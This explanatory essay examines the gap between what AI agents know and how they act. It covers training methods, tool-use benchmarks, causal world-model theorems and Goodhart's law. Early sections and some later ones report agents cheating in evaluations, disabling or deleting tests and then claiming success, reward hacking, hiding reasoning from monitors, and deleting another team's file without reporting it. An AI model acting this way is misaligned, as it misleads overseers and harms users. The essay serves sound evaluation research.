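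Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, where agents search a simulated computer system for a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, by doing something outside the task's scope or against its rules. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, an article on the news site The Decoder, describes two patterns in the reasoning that AISI quotes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and carried them out anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview acknowledged the rules but made exceptions for itself.

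AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often said that the action had been allowed. AISI thinks that some of this may be genuine misunderstanding, which is plausible because the task in these tests is to break into a system and the rules only limit which parts the agent may attack. Answers given afterwards are also weak evidence of what the models knew when they acted, since the question suggests that something was wrong.

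The models often wrote nothing about the cheating at the time, but this doesn't show that they were unaware of it. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much to reason before each action, and it rarely wrote reasoning for the actions that AISI classed as cheating. Rogero adds that penalising models in training for suspicious reasoning can teach them to hide that reasoning while they continue to cheat.

Cases also occur in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions for the research group Transluce. In one session, an agent updating a set of tests deleted one that it couldn't get to work, mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, and then told the user that it had converted the tests. Other agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them. Severe cases of weakening checks occurred in 1.9% of sessions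 in a public dataset, and severe cases of overstating success in 1.8%. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%.

### Whether the cheating serves an aim

Most of this behaviour looks too organised to be a slip. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on games and reports that they acknowledged the rules, dismissed legitimate moves, and almost always cheated again once they had started. The repetition is unlikely to be chance, but it could also come from misunderstanding a rule. The written acknowledgements are stronger evidence because they show that the model could state the rule it broke.

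*When agents prefer hacking to failure* tested four models on a simple sorting task, some versions of which were impossible. On the impossible versions, agents often cheated even when the prompt explicitly forbade it, and they often wrote that they were taking a dishonest route to avoid failing. An agent that does this is acting consistently with the aim of passing, which is not its user's aim.

OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research tested for such an aim more directly. As Rogero describes it, they used extra training to give o3 particular beliefs about what users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward. When these conflicted, o3 strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and more so as its original training progressed. This method can distinguish an aim from a habit, because a habit shouldn't change when the agent's beliefs about the grader do. It doesn't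 establish why o3 or any other model cheated in METR's tests, where nobody had altered the models' beliefs.

The evidence favours a competing aim more clearly for reward hacking than for the shop. Missing knowledge could still explain the many runs in which the agent never questioned its method. Choices that follow no aim at all are hardest to find here, though the agents that argued against disabling tests and then disabled them may be examples. Checking whether agents still disable the tests when doing so no longer changes the apparent result would help show whether they were pursuing an aim.

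### Cheating rates in December 2026

More recent models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports much higher rates for xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). The estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a plausible range from 1.2% to 7.8%. But this imprecision is too small to account for the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

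These rates aren't comparable with METR's from 2025, because the tasks are different and METR's highest figures come from a task that was unusually easy to cheat on. They also don't measure what a model knew. Suppose one agent notices a shortcut in 10 of 100 runs and takes it every time, while another notices one in all 100 runs and takes it in 10. Both cheat in 10% of runs, even though the second usually refrains when it notices a shortcut.

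A high cheating rate doesn't have to mean poor understanding either. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated the most and was also the best model overall on the household videos.

Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Only a record of what the agent looked at before the deletion could show whether it knew the file was in use or never checked.

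## Training and longer reasoning that bring actions closer to knowledge

Instructions barely changed how often METR's agents cheated, and stronger wording didn't make Gemma 2 27B follow its own calculations in the bandit test. Unlike a prompt, training changes the parameters that produce the choice. Developers can reward good choices, which may make a model use more of what it already knows, or they can teach it more about the effects of its actions.

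### Rewarding a rationale together with its action

Schmied and colleagues trained the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 by rewarding good choices in the button games. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training makes those that earn higher rewards more likely.

At each step, the model read the record of earlier presses, then wrote a rationale and named a button in at most 256 tokens. The software pressed that button and returned the reward. If it found no valid button in the text, it pressed one at random and gave a penalty of 5 points. Sixteen games of 50 steps each produced 800 pieces of text to learn from, each with a reward.

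The training program then worked out how well things had gone from each step onward. It added up the rewards from that step to the end of the game and subtracted a baseline. The result, called the advantage (A), is positive when the rest of the game went better than expected. Finally, the program adjusted the model's parameters to increase

average of min(r × A, clip(r) × A) − β × (distance from the original model)

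Here r is the probability of the text under the adjusted model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it, and clip(r) keeps that ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose a step has an advantage of 2. Making its text 10% more likely gives 2.2 and making it 20% more likely gives 2.4, but larger increases still give 2.4, so they bring no further benefit until the model plays new games. The last term, with β set to 0.05, penalises the model for moving away from what the original Gemma would have written.

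The text in this formula includes both the rationale and the action. If the game goes well, training makes the whole text more likely without checking whether the rationale was correct or whether the action followed from it. If a model wrongly wrote that green had the highest value, pressed orange by mistake and then earned a lot, it would become more likely to repeat both the false statement and the mismatch. Over thousands of games such accidents should mostly cancel out, because actions that follow from good reasoning earn more on average. The method therefore rewards agreement between knowledge and action, but only indirectly.

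### More buttons tried and less copying

After 30,000 training updates, Gemma 2 2B tried about half of the ten buttons, 12 percentage points more than at the start. With 20 buttons, the gain was 13 points. After 10,000 updates, however, the model was trying fewer buttons than at the start.

Training also reduced frequency bias. When the record repeated a button up to ten times, the 2B model's rate of choosing that button fell from 70% to 35%. Most of the decrease went to buttons that were neither the most frequent nor the highest-reward, which rose from 8% to 35% of choices. Some of these choices may have been sensible tests of untried buttons, and others may have been close to random. The bias remained strong when the record repeated a button more than ten times, and across all records the trained model still copied the frequent choice 67% of the time, down from 96%.

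The 2B model also ended its games with less regret. The paper is inconsistent about the 9B model. According to the main text, training lowered its regret, but according to the appendix, the untrained model did better in the main comparison. Schmied and colleagues suggest that training made the model explore more, which lowers reward in a game of only 50 steps. That is plausible, since few buttons are worth trying in the 20-button game.

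Rewarding exploration directly had a larger effect. When the researchers added a bonus of 1 point during training for each press of an untried button, the 2B model's coverage rose from 50% to 70%, and its regret fell further. Because the bonus rewards the press itself, a model could learn to try new buttons without connecting this to the information the press would reveal.

In tic-tac-toe, a win counted 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent that moved at random, training raised the 2B model's average score from 0.15 to 0.75. A score of 0.15 means that wins outnumbered losses by 15 per 100 games, although the paper describes it as winning 15% of games. Against a strong search program, the average rose from −0.95 to 0, the best possible result against flawless play. Much of the improvement depended on the prompt listing the legal moves. Without the list, the score against the random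 player reached only 0.45.

In tic-tac-toe, unlike in the bandit task, moves have consequences to foresee, but the researchers didn't test what the model knew about them. The model may have got better at using what it knew, or it may have learned for the first time which moves lead to a loss.

### The gap after training

Schmied and colleagues say in their abstract that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they didn't measure the gap again after training. They had measured it only in the 27B model, and they trained only the two smaller versions. Their claim therefore rests on better exploration and lower regret, and training could produce both without changing how well a model's actions match its calculations. They also write that they don't consider this kind of training a complete solution.

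*Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* describes a related method that also selects reasoning by how well the game went. The model plays, the researchers select the games with low regret, and the model trains on those games, including its own written reasoning, before playing again. The method requires calculating regret, which is easy in a simulated bandit but hard in a task where nobody knows the best action.

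*PaperGuide* did measure the gap after training, though in one small test. Its agents answer questions about scientific papers by searching them. The researchers wanted to fix a failure they saw in small models, which would correctly work out that the answer was in another section and then repeat the same search. They first trained Qwen2.5 models on example runs produced by a larger model, each of which began with a short plan. They then used reinforcement learning with separate rewards for the plan and the rest of the run:

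reward for the run = 1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0

reward for the plan = (reward for the run) × (a score for how confident the model was in its plan)

The plan is meant to represent the "knowing" and the searches the "doing", but neither reward depends on whether the agent followed its plan. An agent that wrote a confident plan, ignored it and still found the right answer would get full credit. The trained agents needed 31.3% fewer turns than agents with ordinary fine-tuning and answered slightly more questions correctly. A narrower gap between knowing and doing could explain why they repeated fewer searches, but they may also have just learned to stop sooner.

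The three-button bandit described earlier tested the gap itself. After reasoning correctly, the trained model chose correctly 50.3% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the untrained model. The training included no bandit tasks, so the improvement carried over from a very different task.

The improvement is still small, and the starting point was poor. The trained model's reasoning was right in under a fifth of steps. The two models also reasoned correctly in different situations, and those where the trained model did so may have been easier. *PaperGuide* comes closest here to direct evidence that training narrows the gap, but most of the failures remain after training.

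### Copying an expert and reasoning for longer

Schmied and colleagues also trained Gemma 2 2B to imitate the UCB rule. They generated 32,000 games for each type of bandit and made two versions of the data, one with only the expert's choices and one that also included the calculation for every button and a concluding sentence. In one of their examples, two buttons are still untried, and the expert's text includes a statement that not all actions have been selected, followed by the choice of one of the two. Gemma 2 27B often got this step wrong after writing out its values.

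Both versions of the training brought the model's regret close to UCB's. The model trained only on choices did as well as the one also trained on the reasoning, so a language model can learn to explore without writing anything first. This training needs an expert to copy, however, and for most real tasks no program can compute the right action. *When Greedy Wins* also found that models trained to imitate UCB outperformed it on average by exploring less, so they had not quite learned the expert's rule.

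Written reasoning mattered a great deal when the model learned from rewards instead of an expert. Gemma 2 2B trained without rationales barely matched the untrained model with rationales. With a limit of 16 or 64 tokens per step, the model learned to write short rationales that didn't help. Doubling the usual limit to 512 raised its performance to that of the trained 9B model, and its rationales grew longer during training. But this can take many tokens, about 25,000 for a single game of 50 presses.

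More reasoning doesn't help every model. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used prompting to force Llama 3.1 8B models to reason at length before acting. These models had been trained to imitate expert demonstrations that contained no such reasoning. Their success rate fell from 47.3% to zero on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and from 80.5% to 25.8% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. The same prompting slightly helped a model without the imitation training, raising its success rate on ALFWorld from 25.0% to 28.4%.

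### Teaching an agent what its actions do

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* is mainly about training that adds causal knowledge. An agent that only copies an expert never sees what other actions would have led to. At each point in an expert's run, Zhang and colleagues therefore had the model propose several alternative actions, carried them out, and recorded the results. On a flight-booking site, for example, the agent might enter an invalid date and see an error message.

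The model then trained to predict these results before it trained to copy the expert. For each situation s, action a and result s′, the training reduced

loss = −log P(s′ | s, a)

A model that gave the actual result a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 0.05 would have a loss of 3.0. As in the bandit, no hidden cause affects both the action and its result, so the model learns to estimate P(s′ | s, do(a)). The same parameters then choose the actions, but the agent doesn't have to make a prediction first.

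In an alternative method, self-reflection, the model compared the results of the expert's action and its own alternative, and wrote an explanation of why the expert's action was better. It then learned to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action. In an online shop, the explanation might be that a red shirt fits the request but costs more than the customer's limit.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. All are success rates except those for the search questions, which measure how closely each answer matches the correct one.

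| Task | Imitation only | With prediction training | With self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| Trip planning (TravelPlanner) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| Calling software tools (BFCLv3) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Customer service (Tau-Bench) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| Search questions (SearchQA) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
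| Online shopping (WebShop) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| Using websites (WebArena-Lite) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Two smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, also improved on every task. Across all 24 combinations of model and task, prediction training added 5.0 points on average and self-reflection 6.5.

### Whether better prediction explains the gains

These results measure success, not how accurately the agents predict, so they can't show whether the agents that learned to predict best also improved most. Self-reflection raised success slightly more without training the model to predict anything, which makes it less likely that learning to predict is the main reason for the gains. In both methods, the model learns from the results of actions the expert didn't take.

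Two comparisons suggest that seeing the results of the alternative actions matters. Zhang and colleagues had a model write reasons for the expert's actions without seeing where the alternatives led. Training on those reasons lowered its scores, to 25.0% on WebShop and 74.2% on ALFWorld. Training the model to prefer the expert's actions to the alternatives, also without showing results, raised its scores by 5.8 points on WebShop and 2.3 on ALFWorld, about half of what prediction training added. This second method might do better with more careful tuning, because training soon broke down and the figures come from the best version before it did.

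Prediction training also worked better when the model tried more alternatives at each point. This may be because it learned more about the effects of its actions, but it also saw more text from the shop or the website, and getting used to how the pages look might help by itself. Shuffling the results among the actions before training would test this. The model would read the same pages but could not learn which action leads to which page, so any remaining gain could not come from learning the effects of actions.

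The choice of actions in the training data also matters. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) adapted the prediction training to work without expert demonstrations. The model attempted each task four times, and the researchers kept three actions and their results from the best attempt. But a model that learns mostly from its best attempts gets fewer examples of the mistakes whose consequences it most needs to learn.

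Even if better causal knowledge produced the gains, the knowing-doing gap may not have narrowed. Suppose an agent acts rightly in 80% of the decisions where it knows the effects of its actions and 30% of those where it doesn't (invented numbers). If training raises the share of decisions where it knows the effects from 50% to 60%, its overall success rises from 55% to 60%, but it still acts rightly in only 80% of the decisions where it knows the effects. The share of all decisions in which it knows the effects and acts wrongly rises from 10% to 12%, because it now knows the effects more often.

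### Knowing when a tool is needed

*From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, June 2026) presents a benchmark that measures both what models know and what they do, and compares models that reason with models that don't. It tested 18 models on 1,076 tasks. In 310 tasks, the model needed outside tools, for instance to look up today's weather. In 398, it needed none, because the available tools did things a language model can do by itself, such as translating or summarising. The other 368 mixed the two.

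The researchers first asked each model which tools a task required, without letting it use any. Separately, they let it do the task and recorded which tools it called. Each answer and each run counted as right or wrong, which gives the same four cells as the table of answers and actions at the start. They summarise the cells with a directional gap:

directional gap = share that knows only − share that acts only

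A positive gap means that the model answers correctly more often than it acts correctly, and a negative one means the reverse. Decisions where both are right count toward both totals and cancel out, so the gap is simply the share of right answers minus the share of right actions. In the invented example with 60 right answers and 40 right actions, the gap is 20 points whether or not the two overlap. The gap therefore doesn't show whether a model acts on what it knows in a particular case, and it can be zero even when performance is very poor. On the mixed tasks, GPT-4o had a gap of exactly zero because it got 5.7% of both answers and actions right, and it got both wrong in 89.4% of tasks.

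The most striking result comes from two variants of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, one that reasons before acting ("thinking") and one that doesn't ("instruct"). The percentages of right answers and actions below are sums of the published cells.

| Tasks | Variant | Right answer | Right action | Directional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools needed | Instruct | 97.1% | 54.5% | +42.58 |
| Tools needed | Thinking | 96.5% | 94.5% | +1.96 |
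| Mixed | Instruct | 4.1% | 8.4% | −4.35 |
| Mixed | Thinking | 6.4% | 15.6% | −9.16 |
| No tools needed | Instruct | 8.0% | 45.2% | −37.18 |
| No tools needed | Thinking | 24.6% | 18.3% | +6.28 |

When tools were needed, the gap fell from 42.58 to 1.96 points. Both variants nearly always answered correctly, so almost all of the change came from their actions. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly turns correct judgments about tools into the matching tool calls.

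The rest of the table suggests that the thinking variant became more likely to use tools in general. When no tools were needed, it still called them in 82% of tasks, so it acted correctly less than half as often as the instruct variant. The instruct variant called tools in about 55% of the tasks that didn't need them, and made exactly the right calls in about the same share of the tasks that did. Across all three kinds of task, the instruct variant acted correctly 35% of the time and the thinking variant 37%.

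Using tools more readily can still be a good policy. Calling a translation tool unnecessarily wastes a little time, but a model that doesn't look up today's weather has to make it up. The thinking variant completed 98% of the tasks that needed tools, compared with 64% for the instruct variant, and did no worse on tasks that didn't need them. But a model can improve in this way without getting better at acting on its judgment about whether a tool is needed.

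The near-perfect answers may also overstate what the model knows. A model that said it needed every tool on offer would probably score almost 100% when tools were needed and zero when they weren't. The instruct variant came close, with 97.1% and 8.0%, so its 42.58-point gap may come more from a habit of answering "yes" than from knowledge it failed to use.

The thinking variant's percentages on the tasks that needed tools match a total of 255 tasks rather than 310, so some runs appear to be missing. Even if it had answered correctly and acted wrongly in every missing run, its gap would be about 19 points, still less than half the other variant's.

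This pair is unusual compared with other models. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5's gap on the same tasks fell from 10.00 to 3.87 points, and Qwen3.5 397B's fell from 6.78 to 4.51. DeepSeek-R1 reasons before acting, but its gap was the largest of all, at 44.51 points.

### When action is ahead of knowledge

The negative gaps mostly come from tasks that needed no tools. The instruct variant of Qwen3 correctly said it needed none in only 8.0% of these tasks, but it did without them in 45.2%. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also had gaps below −20 points on these tasks. The pattern resembles the behavior of the Gemini model in the NetHack questionnaire that avoided overeating despite getting the question wrong. The models may have some sense of what they can do without tools that they don't express when asked. But a model that used tools about half the time regardless of the task would produce the same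 figures.

The instruct variant used no tools in 78% of the tasks where it had correctly answered that it needed none, and in 42% of those where it had wrongly answered that it needed some, so its actions depended somewhat on its judgments. For the thinking variant, the figures were 19% and 18%. Reasoning raised the share of correct judgments on these tasks from 8.0% to 24.6%, but the thinking variant's actions had no visible connection to its judgments.

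Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning shows the gap even more clearly. It called a tool 94% of the time after saying that none was needed, and 85% of the time after saying that one was. GPT-5 judged these tasks most accurately, getting 94% right, but it went without tools about as often when its judgment was correct (59%) as in the few cases when it was wrong (57%).

Reasoning can widen the gap by adding knowledge that the model doesn't act on, as in the invented example above. On the mixed tasks, GPT-5.5 named the right tools 71% of the time, far more often than most models without reasoning, but it used exactly the right ones in only 15% of tasks.

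Some of these calls may not be mistakes. The researchers used a general rubric for what language models can do to decide whether a task needed a tool, rather than testing each model without the tool. A model that calls a summarising tool because it would otherwise miss something is therefore marked wrong. A model may also treat the presence of a tool as a hint that the user wants it used. The question about which tools are necessary carries no such hint, so a model could honestly answer that a tool is unnecessary and still reasonably call it.

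### A choice made in the rationale

Reasoning before acting could close the gap by making the model's choice depend on what it knows. Alternatively, the model could make the decision in its written reasoning and copy the conclusion into its action, while the choices it makes without reasoning stay the same. In that case, the agent would do well as long as its written reasoning was right, but it could still ignore a fact it would have stated correctly if asked.

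Reward training seems to improve actions mostly through the reasoning the model writes, since Gemma 2 2B gained little when it trained without rationales. Okcu and colleagues' maze experiments are consistent with this, because inserting different reasoning usually changed the model's move even when the map stayed the same. In the household videos, asking Gemini 3.8 Flash to write down what had changed corrected some of its choices without any training.

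The Gemma model that copied only UCB's choices wrote no rationale and still explored nearly as well as UCB, so it must have learned to explore through its direct choices. It isn't clear that it used any knowledge to do this, since a model can copy a rule's choices without being able to explain them. The shopping agents collapsed when they had to reason at length, which suggests that a skill learned through either direct choice or written reasoning may not be available through the other, although the agents may also have failed because long reasoning disrupted the format of their answers.

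To find out which kind of change a training method makes, researchers could train a model with rationales and then have it act without them. If its choices stayed good, the training would have changed the direct choice as well. They could also ask the model separately about the effects of each option and check whether a correct answer would have prevented its mistakes. Schmied and colleagues' comparison doesn't answer this question, because they trained separate models with and without rationales, and a model that never wrote rationales had no chance to learn from them.

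When an agent makes its choice in the text, a person or a program can read the text and stop a bad action before the agent takes it. That works only if the agent writes its real reasons and then follows them. In the tests of tool use, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated that it needed no tool, it called one anyway 94% of the time.

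## What causal knowledge guarantees about pursuing a goal

Training and longer reasoning can bring a model's actions closer to its knowledge, but neither ensures that they match. Mathematical results establish a firmer link, mostly from performance to knowledge. An agent that does well enough in enough different conditions must have learned how its environment works, though an agent with that knowledge may still do poorly.

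### Recovering a causal model from an agent's choices

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes an environment as a set of variables that affect one another, such as a drug, an illness and its symptoms. The agent sees some of the variables and makes one decision. Somebody then intervenes, for example by giving every patient the drug, and tells the agent about the change. The agent has to decide well in the new conditions without practising in them.

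Richens and Everitt consider an agent that chooses optimally after every intervention of this kind. They prove that someone who sees only the agent's choices, and knows how much each outcome is worth, can work out the causal model of everything that affects the outcome's value, including which variables influence which and how strongly. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the recovered model is approximate, and its errors grow in proportion to the agent's regret as long as the regret is small.

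The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Say a doctor decides whether to flag patients as high-risk. Compared with doing nothing, flagging is worth 2 points if the patient is ill and −1 if the patient is healthy. Let p be the chance that a patient who has been given a certain drug is ill. An experimenter who doesn't know p sends the doctor to a ward where each patient has had the drug with probability q and is otherwise certain to be healthy. The doctor knows q but can't tell the patients apart. The average gain from flagging is

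q × (2p − (1 − p)) − (1 − q) = 3pq − 1

An optimal doctor starts flagging when q passes 1/(3p). If that happens at q = 0.5, then p must be 67%. (If the doctor never flags anyone, the experimenter tries a ward where the other patients are all certain to be ill.) The experimenter then repeats the test with patients who were kept off the drug. If the doctor now starts flagging at q = 0.4, 83% of those patients are ill. The experimenter can therefore infer from the doctor's decisions alone that the drug lowers the rate of illness from 83% to 67%.

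A doctor who sometimes gives up as much as 0.1 points might change at any q between 0.45 and 0.55. The experimenter could then say only that p lies between 61% and 74%.

The assumptions are demanding. The agent must have low regret after every local intervention, which changes a variable without regard to the others, and after every random mixture of such interventions. No language model in the studies described so far has passed a test like that. The best decision must also depend on the environment, since a doctor's decisions would reveal nothing if flagging everyone were always right. The proof holds for "almost all" environments, and the exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how widely outcomes vary but not their average.

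The theorem also requires that the decision doesn't alter the variables that determine how good it is. Flagging patients meets this requirement because it doesn't make them ill. Navigating a maze or ordering stock doesn't meet it, because each step changes where the agent is and each order changes what is in stock. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to such tasks, but the proof doesn't cover them.

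### From a causal model to a good policy

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a complete causal model is enough to identify an optimal policy for any goal after any intervention. An approximate model is enough to identify a policy whose regret grows in proportion to the model's errors.

"Identify" here means that the model contains enough information to work out the policy. The policy still has to be computed, and the agent then has to follow it. For example, the rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but people who know the rules perfectly often can't work out what that move is.

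In the ward example, a doctor who knows that p is 67% and q is 0.6 has enough information to calculate that flagging gains 0.2 points on average. The doctor might never do the calculation, or might do it and then act out of habit. When Gemma 2 27B pressed buttons greedily, it was often failing to follow what it had computed. Hao and colleagues' system ruled out this failure by leaving the final choice to an ordinary program.

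Richens and Everitt call a causal model necessary and sufficient for learning low-regret policies, but an agent with such a model won't necessarily have low regret.

### Agents that can reach long sequences of goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for tasks in which actions do change the situation. The environment has finitely many states and fixed rules. The agent sees its full state and can get from any state to any other. It receives goals made up of subgoals to reach in order. Its failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, it achieves each goal at least 90% as often as that agent.

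If this holds for all goals with up to n subgoals, the agent's policy determines the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an action works half the time, an agent that succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.1) reveals that probability to within 0.11 on goals of up to 51 steps, and to within 0.03 on goals of up to 501 steps. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.9) reveals it to within 0.10 on goals of up to 501 steps. Long goals are so demanding that even modest success at them requires accurate knowledge.

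The proof again uses the point at which the agent's choice switches. For example, suppose a robot will push a door 100 times and must first commit to one of two goals: that the door opens at most r times, or that it opens more than r times. If the door opens on 30% of pushes, the robot is more likely to achieve "more than r" when r is below 30, and "at most r" when r is 30 or higher. From the value of r at which the robot switches goals, we can tell how often it expects the door to open.

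Agents that look only one step ahead are an exception, because they can do their job without a world model. Someone choosing between two buttons for a single press needs to know which one works more often, but the choice is the same whether they work 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that one can recover nothing useful about the probabilities from such an agent, even if its choices are perfect.

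The method was also tested on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average when the agents did well on most long goals.

Language models usually choose with some randomness, but this theorem assumes an agent that always acts the same way in the same circumstances. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) removes that assumption and requires low regret only on average. The argument rests on a simple calculation. Suppose the better of two bets wins 80% of the time and the other wins 20%. An agent that picks the worse bet one time in ten wins 74% of the time, which is 7.5% less than the best possible. To have less regret than that, an agent must pick the worse bet less often, so low regret limits how often it can act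 against the facts.

Nayebi extends part of the result to environments that the agent can't fully see, and points out that in all such theorems, good performance shows only that an agent has learned the distinctions its goals test.

### Right answers and wrong actions

A language model that describes effects correctly but acts badly doesn't contradict any of these results. The theorems assume that an agent acts well and conclude that its policy encodes a model of the environment. An agent that walks into walls doesn't meet that assumption, so the theorems imply nothing about what it knows. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might have learned a world model and still fail because it plans badly. They also write that their theorem proves that a world model exists in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)".

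The theorems don't cover what an agent writes about its environment either. If an agent has low regret on every goal, its choices encode a correct model of that environment. It could still give wrong answers about the effects of its actions, just as a cyclist may balance well but explain balancing badly.

Answering questions is also a kind of action, though. If a language model correctly answers thousands of varied questions about a maze, its question-answering policy encodes a good deal about the maze. The same network produces the moves, but in response to a different prompt, and the information that determines its answers need not determine its moves.

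Researchers could use the switching method to measure the difference. They would ask an agent how often the door opens, and separately find the r at which it changes its bet. An agent that answers 30% but switches at 60 is betting as if the door opened twice as often as it says. Both measurements would be in the same units, unlike a probe's accuracy and a count of correct actions. Researchers would still have to check that the agent understood the bets.

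### How much better knowledge can add

How much an agent gains from better knowledge depends on how it acts when it has that knowledge and when it doesn't:

success = k × u + (1 − k) × b

Here k is the share of decisions in which the agent's knowledge is correct, u is how often it acts correctly in those decisions, and b is how often it acts correctly in the others.

Suppose an agent's knowledge is right for 90% of its decisions. It acts correctly on that knowledge in 25% of those decisions, and it succeeds in 10% of the decisions where its knowledge is wrong. Its overall success rate is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.10, or 23.5%. Perfect knowledge would raise this to only 25%. If the agent's knowledge stayed the same but it acted correctly on what it knew 90% of the time, it would succeed in 82% of its decisions.

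Each extra point of knowledge adds u − b points of success, here 0.15, while each extra point of use adds k, here 0.9. Knowledge adds more than use for an agent that knows the effects in only 30% of decisions, but acts rightly in 80% of those and 10% of the rest. That agent gains 0.7 points from a point of knowledge and 0.3 from a point of use. Better causal knowledge helps an agent most when it knows little and already acts on what it knows.

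The same formula applies to some of the measurements described earlier. "Perfect use" means acting rightly whenever the knowledge is right.

| Case | Success now | With perfect knowledge | With perfect use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented agent | 23.5% | 25% | 91% |
| NetHack dangers, seven models | 38% | 47% | 75% |
| Household videos, 16 models | 34% | 34% | 66% |
| GPT-6.1, facts and next actions | 88% | 89.5% | 98% |

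In all three real cases, perfect use of knowledge would add more than perfect knowledge would. But the gains from perfect use are upper limits, because some apparent gaps between knowledge and action come from missing knowledge that the questions didn't test or, for GPT-6.1, from actions that were as good as the ones marked correct.

The column for perfect knowledge is also uncertain, because it depends on the assumption that a model would act on new knowledge as often as it acts on what it already knows.

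### Acting on a correlate of the goal

Even an agent that always acts on its knowledge may be aiming at the wrong thing. Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. His 1975 version, quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019), is that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the law and Marilyn Strathern popularized it.

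David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways this can happen, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. The last column of the table covers an agent that acts on what it knows.

| Form | What goes wrong | Does causal knowledge help? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The measure and the goal go together, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal | Yes |
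| Extremal | The link between them breaks at extreme values | Only if the knowledge covers those values |
| Regressional | The measure is an imperfect guide to the goal | Not by itself |
| Adversarial | Somebody games the measure | No, and it can make gaming easier |

Handing out umbrellas to wet the pavement is a causal error, because it treats something that merely accompanies wet pavement as its cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language model training. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a program that scores answers may learn to reward length. Selecting answers by that score then makes them longer without making them better.

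*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) shows that standard learning methods can make this mistake. In a simple example, a method that could learn from choices made under other policies was misled by a correlation, while a method that learned only from its current policy's choices was not. An agent that knew how its actions would affect the goal itself, and acted on that knowledge, would avoid the mistake.

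The regressional form of Goodhart's law remains even when an agent predicts the effect on the measure exactly. Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an error, and that both vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. An option that scores 3 has an expected true value of only 1.5, because high scores come partly from lucky errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of pushing the measure too far depends on how common very large errors are. It can be merely useless for the goal or harmful, and harm is more likely when very large errors are common. An agent could avoid some of this by allowing for the errors, but only if it was pursuing the goal rather than the score.

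Causal knowledge can therefore make the adversarial form worse. An agent that aims for the score will use better knowledge of what affects the score, including ways to raise it without doing the task. METR's agents had to understand how the scoring software worked to fool it.

### Whether a gap makes models safer

A knowing-doing gap limits how well an agent can pursue any goal, including a harmful one. Suppose a harmful plan needs ten actions in a row and fails if any of them is wrong. An agent that takes the right action 82% of the time would complete the plan in 14% of attempts. One that does so 23.5% of the time would complete it about once in two million attempts. On this reading, a model is less dangerous as an agent than its detailed knowledge of dangerous subjects suggests.

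But the gap also makes a model's stated understanding weaker evidence that the model is safe. If a company asks a model whether deleting a shared file would harm other teams, a correct answer shows that the model can recognise the harm when asked, but not that it will check before it deletes something. In the invented example, the agent would score 90% if an examiner only asked it questions and 23.5% if the examiner watched it act.

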